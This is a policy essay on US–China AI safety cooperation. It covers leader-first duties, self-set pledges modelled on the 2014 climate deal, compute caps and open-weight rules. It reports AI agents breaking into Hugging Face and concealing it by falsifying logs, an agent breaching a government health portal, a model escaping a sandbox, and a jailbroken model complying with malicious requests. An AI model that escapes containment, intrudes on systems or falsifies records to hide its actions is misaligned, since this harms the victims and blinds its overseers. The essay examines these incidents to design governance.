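The best evidence for placing duties on AI leaders first comes from American laboratories. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to conceal it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Neither victim helped build the agents. OpenAI had the records and could stop the agents, so it was best placed to prevent the damage and to explain it afterwards.

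These cases fit the argument closely, but they may exaggerate the difference between the two countries. Outsiders can only count incidents that someone detects and makes public. If Chinese companies publish almost nothing about new risks, outsiders might never learn of a similar escape in a Beijing laboratory. The record is therefore good evidence that leading American companies have created serious risks, but weaker evidence that Chinese companies have not.

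In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems while researchers test it. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the escape, according to The Standard. The escape was less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened under test conditions and nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Kimi K3 damaged anyone's systems. But it shows that a model from a company behind the frontier can already evade the kind of controls developers rely on to contain agents.

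Exempting followers from safety duties is more dangerous when they release open-weight models, because a Chinese developer such as Moonshot cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. If only American developers had safety duties, anyone who wanted an agent without restrictions could download a Chinese one only a few months behind American models.

Open models have also helped limit the harm. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July attack because more restricted American models had proved less useful. A rule that stopped all open releases would take this tool away from defenders. A narrower rule could require developers in any country to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights.

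Chinese companies may soon create other risks that now come mainly from the leaders. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The company may not succeed, and the phrase could describe something modest. But a company that tries to automate the improvement of its models should have to control that process, even if its current model ranks tenth in the world.

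Chinese developers could meet an international duty to contain AI agents. In 2023 they delayed their chatbots for months while the country's internet regulator finished its rules. In May 2026 Chinese regulators told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The international duty would therefore be close to what their government already expects of them.

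The evidence supports extra duties for the leaders on disclosure, test methods and research funding, where they know more and would lose little, but it does not support excusing followers from controlling a dangerous model. Chinese negotiators could see this arrangement as non-discriminatory, since Beijing similarly asks the nuclear powers with the largest arsenals to do more while asking all of them to follow the same rules of conduct. They would be less likely to accept it if American companies also wrote all the tests.

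## The 2014 US–China climate announcement and separate national pledges

Leader-first duties only work if the two governments agree on who is ahead. Self-differentiated pledges, which each state sets for itself and announces within a shared framework, don't require that agreement. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping used this method for climate change on 12 November 2014, when they jointly announced different targets for their countries in Beijing. A year later, nearly every country adopted the same method in the Paris Agreement. The results are now fairly clear, since the American target was due in 2025 and China's emissions may already have peaked.

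### Nine months of secret talks

In January 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry asked Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, what to do next with China. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their climate targets together in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for an APEC summit. In the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019), Stern recalled that he liked the idea but doubted that China, given its ties to other developing countries, would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States.

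Kerry and Stern took the proposal to Beijing in February. In the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014), the two governments publicly agreed only to share information about their plans for after 2020. Obama wrote privately to Xi in March and again in September. The journalist Jeff Goodell recounts in *How a deal was sealed* that Chinese officials said in the summer that a deal might have to wait until 2015. In September, Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli met Obama in New York and told him that Xi wanted to go ahead.

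China proposed figures only in the last week of October, when it offered to stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Chinese negotiators said that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had already approved 2030. Stern and his colleagues feared that critics at home would call this a licence to pollute for another 16 years. They knew that China had an internal goal of getting 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and they pressed Beijing to publish it.

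The Chinese hesitated, and they also wanted wording about the different obligations of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept. The two teams settled both points the day before the summit began. China made its 20 per cent goal public and agreed to try to peak early, and the Americans accepted a sentence on differentiated responsibilities with a qualification.

The American target also came largely from existing plans. It combined cuts the government expected under current law with further cuts Obama could order without Congress. In June the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed its Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon from power stations by 30 per cent by 2030, and US negotiators used it to show they were serious. According to Stern, each government had to be "adequately comfortable" with the other's target before the presidents would appear together.

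### Two targets that differed in kind

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) sets out the two targets in a single paragraph:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level in 2025 | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 |
| "Best efforts" | To reach 28 per cent | To peak early |
| Energy supply | No target | Around 20 per cent of primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 |

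Each government said it "intends" to achieve its target and to raise its ambition over time. That verb is weaker than the ones lawyers use for a binding duty. The American target covered all greenhouse gases, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, while the Chinese peak covered only carbon dioxide. China did not say how high the peak would be. The US copy of the announcement mentions the United States first, while the copy in China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) mentions China first.

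Stern defended the difference by arguing that a mature economy can cut emissions from their present level, whereas a country growing by 9 or 10 per cent a year cannot do so without upheaval. Such a country can still keep emissions below the level they would otherwise reach, which he thought could be just as hard. He therefore described the American duty as different from China's, without conceding that it was greater.

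Each government could explain the result to its own public without adopting the other's reasons. Obama could point out that China, which had no target under the Kyoto Protocol, had set a date for its emissions to peak. Xi could point out that China kept room to grow while the United States cut first and in absolute terms, as China thought a rich country with a long history of emissions should.

Both countries' pledges drew complaints. The American columnist Charles Krauthammer called the agreement the most one-sided deal since the sale of Manhattan for $24. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse replied that China could not wait until New Year's Eve 2029 to build 1,000 gigawatts of clean power. King reports in *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal* that, a month later, Chinese officials suggested the American target should have been higher.

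### Six words from Beijing to Paris

The two presidents committed themselves to a global agreement reflecting common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances", a qualification the Americans had obtained. In December 2014 the same wording resolved a deadlock at the UN climate talks in Lima. The main bloc of developing countries wanted the states that the 1992 convention had classed as rich to take on commitments first. The United States and the European Union refused, because emissions from countries such as China had grown so much since then. With the talks running a day late, Stern met his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, and they offered the sentence from their announcement as a compromise.

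Observers read the result differently. Jacobs (2014) thought it breached the "firewall" between developed and developing countries. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (2015) suggested that the added words could make the principle dynamic, so that a country's duties would change as its circumstances did. In the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, however, Deng's *An Arduous Tug of War* (2014) presented the same sentence as the return of a principle that many developing countries considered a red line. The Daily Herald's *At U.N. climate talks, a crack in rich-poor barrier* quoted Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists as saying that both sides could interpret the paragraph "as they choose to".

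China had not dropped the older principle of differentiation. The Diplomat's *Lima Climate Change Optimism Returns to Earth* (2014) reported that Chinese negotiators still backed India's calls for more references to it. China also belonged to a group of like-minded developing countries that, according to Third World Network's *TWN Lima Update No. 26* (2014), made the principle its top priority. The episode is good evidence that Beijing will accept a formula without lists of countries, but not that it will stop asking for recognition that countries differ.

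The Paris Agreement of December 2015 repeats the formula almost exactly ("in the light of different national circumstances") and has three main working parts:

- National pledges. Each country writes its own target and submits a new one every five years. The World Economic Forum's *What should we watch for at the Paris climate talks?* (2015) described how much freedom governments had already agreed on at Lima: a country could choose its own baseline, and could offer a number, an aspiration or a list of policies.
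- Common reporting rules. Every two years, countries report their emissions and their progress in a common format, and experts review the reports. Developing countries that lack the capacity may report in less detail.
- Periodic strengthening. Each new pledge should go further than the last, and every five years all the parties together assess how far their pledges fall short of the shared temperature goal.

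The Paris Agreement legally requires a country to submit a pledge and report on it, but not to achieve it. This allowed Barack Obama to join and Donald Trump to leave without a Senate vote.

China accepted common reporting only after a long argument. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, it refused to let outsiders review what it reported about its emissions. Stern recalled that Obama and Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. In under an hour, the group agreed on "international consultations and analysis" of each country's own report. An AI agreement would need something similar, and the Copenhagen talks suggest that it should avoid the word "inspection".

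### The results by 2026

The United States missed its 2025 target. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, estimate that emissions rose by 2.4 per cent in 2025 and ended the year 18 per cent below their 2005 level, about two-thirds of the promised cut. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects a reduction of 26 to 29 per cent in 2030 under current policy, which would meet the target about five years late.

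The Clean Power Plan never took effect because the Supreme Court blocked it in February 2016 and the first Trump administration later repealed it. Much of the reduction in US emissions came from the decline of coal, which generated 64 per cent less electricity in 2025 than at its peak in 2007. In 2014 the political scientist David Victor asked whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement". Events since then suggest it was largely an Obama agreement.

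The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. It is the only country to have left twice, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026), and has withheld its emissions data from the UN for the first time. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reported that the United States had also decided to leave the underlying UN climate convention. That exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

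China seems likely to meet its 2014 targets early. Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) dates the latest peak in emissions to March 2024, followed by a plateau. *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* (Myllyvirta, 2026) estimates that emissions fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025. They fell by about another 0.5 per cent over the first three quarters of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*. Official Chinese figures put the non-fossil share of energy at close to 20 per cent in 2024, six years before the announcement's target date of 2030.

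It is not yet certain that China's emissions have peaked. Part of this year's fall comes from the war in the Middle East, which cut oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and Myllyvirta expects oil use to recover if prices drop, according to Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026). A year earlier, he warned that Chinese policymakers had left themselves room for emissions to rise for several more years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China emissions flat in third quarter as solar surges* (2025).

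In September 2025 China pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. Srivastava (2025), in *COP30*, noted that experts considered this modest, and that China was on track to miss its 2020–25 goal for carbon emitted per unit of economic output. But the 2035 target was China's first pledge of an absolute cut, the kind the United States had made in 2014. No treaty body had reclassified China before it made this pledge, and it still counts itself a developing country in climate talks.

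It is unclear how much the 2014 announcement contributed to these results. Cheap solar panels and a slump in construction probably did more to flatten China's emissions than a goal its leaders had already set. The announcement's effect on diplomacy is clearer, because it supplied the wording that broke the deadlock at the Lima talks. China also kept its pledges after the United States had left the Paris Agreement twice, which suggests that separate pledges can survive one country's withdrawal. If China had agreed to peak its emissions only in exchange for American cuts, the deal might well have collapsed in 2017, when Trump first announced that the United States would leave.

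### A paired announcement on AI

No government has proposed the following text. It applies the method of 2014 to AI, and the dates and numbers are only illustrations. Suppose that the two presidents meet in 2027 and announce two pledges each:

| Pledge | How the other country could check it |
|---|---|
| United States: from January 2028, government testers get 30 days with every new frontier model before its release | Compare the testers' dated public summary with the release date |
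| United States: by June 2028, publish a manual of methods for containing AI agents, and update it yearly | Read the manual and try the methods on Chinese models |
| China: from January 2028, developers test every advanced open-weight model for the ability to break into networks, and publish the results before the weights | Download the weights and repeat the tests |
| China: by the end of 2028, every registered agent service passes a yearly shutdown drill | Read the published results, and run drills on services that Chinese companies sell abroad |

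Like the climate targets, the AI pledges differ in kind, and each builds on something the country already has. American companies have the most capable models and longer experience of safety research. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. They require models to be registered and tested. Chinese regulators first used this system to control information online, and have since extended it to companion chatbots, agents and the labeling of AI-generated content.

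Two parts of the announcement would be identical for both countries. The first is a common format for reporting incidents. If an agent gains access to a computer system outside its developer's control, the developer's government would send the other government a standard form within 72 hours, stating when the developer noticed, which networks the agent reached, whether it is still running, and whether it copied itself. A fuller report would follow within 30 days. The second is a review date one year after the announcement, when both governments would publish their results and their next pledges, which could not be weaker than the last. The Paris Agreement's five-year interval would be far too long, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

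China's promise about open-weight models is the easiest to verify, because anyone with enough chips can download a model and test it, although testers may disagree about how hard to test it. Its promise about shutdown drills is harder to verify, because American officials could not try a service that companies offer only inside China. The American testing pledge covers models awaiting release, so it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI was still testing. The incident form would cover such a case only if the developer noticed the escape and told its government.

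Washington could defend the package because it would get safety tests on Chinese open-weight models. Beijing could say that the Americans were accepting a delay and sharing their knowledge, while China remained free to publish open models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) warns against using the talks to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. China would more readily accept a testing rule it wrote itself than one from Washington, though American negotiators did press China in 2014 over what to include in its pledge.

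Chinese negotiators would probably find this package easier to call non-discriminatory than a two-class treaty, because it neither ranks China below the United States nor labels it a developing country. In 2014, however, they also held out for wording that recognised differences between countries. In an AI text they might ask for a sentence on equal access to technology, which American officials would take to mean chips.

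### Action in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wants the two governments to bargain even less than they did in 2014. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also warn each other about new threats and share ways to test for them. Sheehan would welcome a binding agreement, but his approach does not depend on one.

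MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the idea and credit Sheehan with the term. They want technical experts to meet regularly on a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Limits on releasing models could come later, once the two sides have built some trust. Their precedent is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons. In their account, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting but not the policy, since each would have kept humans in control anyway.

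In 2014 the United States wanted something that would answer its critics, and it got China to publish the 20 per cent goal, which China had meant to keep private. Under Sheehan's parallel approach, the United States would not have asked. Parallel policies are more durable than a paired announcement because a government acting in its own interest has no reason to stop when the other does. But they will not include steps that a state would take only if its rival did too, such as slowing the training of frontier models. Sheehan accepts that his approach may prove insufficient.

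He also wants to keep bargaining over chips out of the talks. He thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials are only interested in trading safety measures for looser export controls. He argues that a government will not make real progress on a hard technical problem if it takes up the work only as a half-hearted concession. His argument is persuasive about safety work, but Beijing may not consider the arrangement neutral, since it leaves in place the restrictions that the Chinese delegation complained about in Geneva.

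The two sides would gain knowledge of each other. Sheehan expects that in a serious discussion, experts can often tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, even if they cannot verify a promise. Without such contact, each government will assume that the other is neglecting safety to win a race. The benefit depends on who attends. MacCarthy and Schonander report that in Geneva the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted to trade. China now has more researchers to send. A September column in Jewish World Review cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

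Sheehan would decide whether to share sensitive test methods by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to judge each case.

A few measures require some coordination. For incident reports, the two governments would have to agree on a form and on when to send it. The parallel approach and the paired announcement could therefore be combined, with each country choosing its own safety measures and the two negotiating only the communication channel between them.

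### No common unit

Climate negotiators can count emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Gaffney and King could estimate American emissions for 2025 from fuel and economic data while the EPA was withholding its figures, and Myllyvirta makes similar estimates for China. AI safety has no comparable unit. Training compute can be counted, but the same amount produces more capable models every year. The number of reported incidents is a worse measure, because a company can lower it by not looking for incidents.

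Like pledges on AI, the 2014 climate pledges had no common unit. They were a percentage cut, a year and a share of energy supply, but people could still see whether each country had done what it said. A pledge to give testers 30 days with a model is just as clear. The missing unit matters more for judging whether the two countries' efforts are comparable, or whether together they are enough. Nobody could add an American manual to a Chinese shutdown drill and compare the total with a safety goal, the way climate scientists compare national pledges with a temperature limit.

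The objection is also about verification, because outsiders can estimate emissions from coal and oil sales but have no comparable evidence about a model inside a laboratory. Pledges about released models, published documents and services on sale are therefore more useful than pledges about a company's internal conduct, even though some of the worst dangers arise inside companies.

### Pledges that countries had already planned

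A government that writes its own pledge can promise what it already planned to do. The United States and China both did this to some extent in 2014. ZNetwork's *How the US-China Deal Subverted the Lima Climate Talks* argued that the deal's voluntary, self-set targets ended hopes of compulsory cuts and gave developing countries a face-saving way to stop insisting that rich countries bear the burden. The results so far give this criticism some support. The research group Climate Action Tracker estimates that under current policies the world would warm by 2.6°C by the end of the century, well above the Paris goals, The Brussels Times reported.

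Defenders of separate pledges can answer that compulsory targets had failed. Stern said that Kyoto's targets covered only about a quarter of the world's emissions, whereas nearly every country has made a pledge under the Paris Agreement. Publishing an existing plan also lets other governments notice if a country drops it, and gives officials at home an argument against colleagues who want to drop it. The China scholar Orville Schell said in 2014 that Chinese leaders do what they have publicly committed to, out of concern for "face". Their record on the emissions peak fits his view, but their record on carbon intensity, which was also a public goal, does not.

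For AI, an independent group could publish a list of what each country already required on the day of the announcement, alongside the pledges. Readers could then see that, for instance, the Chinese drills were mostly new while the American testing period extended existing practice. This would make an empty pledge embarrassing, though it would not force either government to promise more.

### A floor beneath the pledges

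If one country misses its climate target, global emissions are a little higher, and other countries can partly make up for it. Some AI dangers cannot be offset this way. If one developer publishes a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, other developers' caution does not undo the damage. A commentary in China Daily similarly treated a faulty self-driving car in Shenzhen or San Francisco as a domestic problem, but a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks as a danger to everyone.

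Sheehan could reply that neither government wants such a model released, so each will act without a treaty. That is probably true when both can see the danger clearly. It is less likely to hold when officials are unsure how dangerous a model is and fear that the other country will release one first, because governments are then most tempted to take a chance. Regular exchanges would reduce that fear but might not remove it.

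The better reply is to combine the designs. The two governments could agree on a short list of identical duties as a minimum and make separate pledges on everything else. One duty might forbid any developer to publish the weights of a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons. Another might require a developer to shut down an agent that has escaped, and to warn the other government if it cannot do so. The 2024 nuclear statement is an example of such a shared minimum.

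The 2014 announcement offers little guidance on negotiating a floor, because it did not have one. The nuclear statement was easy to agree on partly because neither country had to change its behavior. A ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would be harder to agree on, because it would restrict China's open-weight developers more than the leading American companies.

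## How equal rules fall unequally on US and Chinese developers

Many rules, such as a ban on publishing dangerous model weights, would affect US and Chinese developers differently even if the wording were identical for both. Even a promise by both countries to stop making their models more capable could close, preserve or widen China's gap with the United States, depending on what triggers the stop.

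### Three ways to stop or slow down

Suppose the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four or seven months, the low and high ends of estimates by Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Suppose the best American model can complete tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, and that this length has been doubling every four months in both countries. A Chinese model four months behind could then complete 8-hour tasks, and one seven months behind could complete tasks of nearly 5 hours. Assume also that Chinese companies can keep improving without copying American models, and that nobody cheats.

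| Rule for both countries | If China trails by 4 months | If China trails by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 16-hour tasks | China draws level after 4 months | China draws level after 7 months |
| Stop today | 16 hours against 8 for as long as the pause lasts | 16 hours against 4.8 for as long as the pause lasts |
| Double no more than once a year | 128 hours against 64 after three years | 128 hours against 38 after three years |

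If both countries must stop at the 16-hour level, American companies stop at once and Chinese companies continue until they catch up. If both must stop today, each gives up the same months of progress, but China stays behind until the pause ends. Only the first rule brings both countries to the same level, and it requires American companies to wait while their rivals keep working.

A shared speed limit is the worst of the three for China, although it sounds milder than a stop. With a four-month lag, the ratio between the two countries stays at two to one, while the difference grows from 8 hours to 64. With a seven-month lag, the ratio stays at 3.4 to one, while the difference grows from about 11 hours to about 90. The lag itself also triples, because each doubling takes a year under the speed limit instead of four months. A Chinese company that is four months behind today's American level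 would therefore need 12 months to reach it, and one that is seven months behind would need 21.

### When the follower learns from the leader

These figures change if Chinese progress depends on American progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower whose own research adds a steady amount of progress each month, while knowledge spreading from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Once the leader halts, the follower has less to learn from it each month, so the follower's progress slows as the gap narrows.

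If a follower trails by *L* months when the leader halts, it needs *L* × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u* months to catch up, where *u* is the ratio of its borrowed progress to its home-grown progress at that point. A Chinese company that owed half its progress to American work (*u* = 1) would need 5.5 months to close a four-month gap, or 9.7 months to close a seven-month gap. If it owed 80 per cent (*u* = 4), it would need about 8 or 14 months.

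In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. He took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He calculated that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress would have to come from the leader. That percentage follows from his assumptions and does not measure China's actual dependence.

People in the industry disagree about how large that dependence is. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, claims that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. An anonymous Chinese engineer, whose essay appeared in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, had answered a similar charge by OpenAI in early 2025. He argued that DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero, a reasoning model, without OpenAI's data because the necessary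 papers, code and engineering methods were already public. But much of that public research was also American, and US companies would presumably publish less of it during a pause. Either way, they could probably pause for somewhat longer than the number of months they are ahead before losing their lead.

A pause that starts on the same date for both countries freezes the gap in ability between them, but companies would keep installing chips, so the later a government secretly broke the agreement, the faster it would advance. In Gan's example, the lagging country needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks the agreement on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 if it waits two. The leader has less and less time to notice and respond, so both countries have to spend more on monitoring. With the costs and stakes he assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile for them after about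 19 months.

Greater equality in chips makes this worse. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The numbers are illustrative, but giving China more chips in the name of fairness would make a pause harder to police.

### A common cap on training compute

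Limits on computing power have much the same effects as limits on capability. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. A freeze would preserve that ratio of about three to one. If each country could add 50 per cent to its stock every year, the ratio would be the same after three years, but the difference would grow from 9.7 million chips to about 33 million. A common ceiling of 10 million would let China catch up, but the United States would have to switch off 4.3 million chips. The American lead in computing power is larger than its lead in chip numbers, because American chips are faster on average.

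A cap on each training run would be less drastic than a cap on national totals. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 325,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days. That is about 2 per cent of the American chips in the CSIS estimate and 7 per cent of the Chinese ones, assuming every chip is as fast as an H100. Many in China are slower. China as a whole probably still has enough chips for such a run, but they belong to many companies. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, gives an older estimate that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. According to the same paper, China could catch up or even take the lead by concentrating its chips in one project better than the United States does.

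A cap on training runs would still let American companies use their other chips for research. Anthropic argues that better algorithms come from experiments, and that a company with more chips can run more experiments. Suppose American methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for the field in general, while Chinese methods become only twice as efficient. After two years, an American training run at the cap would achieve what would take nine times as much compute today, and a Chinese run what would take four times as much. Published research would narrow this gap, and so would restricting research on algorithms as well as compute, as Scher and colleagues propose.

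Distillation weakens the cap in the other direction, because a model trained on another's outputs benefits from computation that is not counted in its own total. A Chinese company could therefore approach the ability of a capped American model with a training run well below the cap. American companies could exploit the same gap by having a model already at the cap write training material for its successor, and they have more chips to do this with. Drafters could close this loophole by counting the computing power a developer spends generating training data. Counting the outputs that one company takes from another's model would be much harder, especially if it uses false accounts.

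Developers can also evade a cap by training abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. It also cites an indictment over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China. A limit that applied only to data centres inside each country would miss training runs abroad. To cover them, the limit would have to apply to the company that orders the training, as the US rule on remote access now does.

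### Whether chip limits slow China

How soon Chinese companies could reach a common cap depends partly on how much US chip controls hold them back. In a paper published on 14 May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs have excellent engineers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that they lack compute. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, and reports that executives at leading Chinese labs complain of a compute shortage.

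Chinese models are only months behind US models despite the export controls. Anthropic attributes this small gap to smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation. It argues that if the United States and its allies shut off these routes, they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the paper to religious doctrine and questions seven of its assumptions. Ding doubts that the next two years will be decisive, pointing out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's date is now 2028. He does not directly deny that chip limits slow Chinese labs.

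He also argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to transform economies and armies. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a short American lead is worth less. The drawbacks of the controls then matter more, because they may push China to build its own advanced chips and supply chains that future controls cannot restrict.

Most accounts agree that the controls have some effect. The engineer in Geopolitechs accepted that they might delay some Chinese breakthroughs but did not think they could decide the race. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as chip controls. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China has kept narrowing the gap anyway, and that Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200 chips to develop its own industry. Turning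 down chips it could buy suggests that Beijing cares more about independence than about catching up this year, which fits Ding's longer view.

Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months is hard to check because it assumes there are no loopholes. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs it wants to restrict. The November rule on remote data centres may partly test the estimate. If companies obey the rule and the gap is still four to seven months at the end of 2027, rented foreign chips probably mattered less than Anthropic believed.

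Judging by Gan's model, the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge matters as well as chips. Halving that rate lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. The model doesn't account for how hard each change would be to achieve, so these results don't establish which policy is better.

Ding's point about slow adoption applies more strongly to the balance of power than to accidents. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and no army or industry had adopted them yet. An agreement to prevent such accidents could be urgent even if AI takes decades to change warfare.

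Anthropic and Ding also disagree about cooperation. Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead. Ding is not convinced that a large lead makes AI safer, and he expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation. Gan's results partly support Anthropic, since a larger gap gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but his model cannot represent resentment.

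Beijing reacted with open resentment to Amodei's September essay, which proposed both a slowdown and chip limits. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

### Open weights, security and testing

A limit on open-weight release would have little effect on leading American developers, because they already keep their best models closed. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all of China's models are open, and that Chinese companies use them to become part of other countries' technology. A ban would stop them from reaching foreign users this way. It would also hurt some American companies that use Chinese models. ChinAI notes that the search company Perplexity has offered its subscribers Moonshot's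 Kimi K2.5 and a version of DeepSeek's R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove censorship.

Anthropic observes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private, so a ban on open weights may be becoming less of a burden on China. The United States is poorly placed to demand a broad ban because the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan praised open models for their "geostrategic value". The United States could compensate China by allowing it better chips in return for limits on open weights, but MacCarthy and Schonander reject that trade because they do not want the safety talks to become a bargain. A ban limited to models that fail a specific test, such as one on biological weapons, would not affect most Chinese releases.

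Security standards for model weights would have a more mixed effect. A developer of closed models has to guard its weights for as long as they are dangerous, while an open-weight developer has to guard them only until publication. American companies would therefore have more to protect, because they keep more of their leading models closed. They would also gain more, because thieves have the most reason to steal from the leader. A standard strict enough to keep out foreign spies would require isolated data centres and vetted staff. A Chinese company that trains in a rented data centre abroad might be unable to meet it, since it does not control the building or the staff.

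Rules on who may use a dangerous model raise a similar problem. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos, so that they could repair their systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A neutral-looking treaty that reserved such models for trusted defenders would, for now, let American companies choose the defenders. Chinese banks and hospitals would have to wait for a Chinese model of similar ability.

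Testing before release would delay both countries' models, but not necessarily by the same amount. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. It also cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. Both sources have an interest in the comparison, and a developer can run tests without publishing the results. If an American model passed a required test in one month and a Chinese model took three, a four-month American lead in finished models would become a six-month lead in released ones.

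Open-weight models would face a stricter test than closed ones because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, while the developer of a closed model can correct faults after release. Before an open-weight model is published, testers would have to try removing its safeguards themselves. The greater danger justifies the extra work, but most of that work would fall on Chinese companies.

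Tests for hacking ability could also give one government an advantage. A model under test may discover flaws in widely used software, and China has rules that may oblige companies to report such flaws to the state. Ding concedes some merit in Anthropic's warning that the Communist Party would have had first access to Mythos if a Chinese company had built it, though he cites a study that found it unclear whom the rules cover. American officials who test models before release would get early access too. Both governments would need to promise to report new flaws promptly to the software's makers.

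### Verification built into chips and the H20 dispute

Chips could help inspectors check compliance with a limit on training. A chip might report its location, record how much computation it has done, or stop working without a valid permit. Inspectors would then need to visit data centres less often, which both governments would welcome. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, describes a scenario in which they might want such tools. In it, both governments have merged their AI companies into national projects, and a dangerous AI system then frightens them into limiting new training runs.

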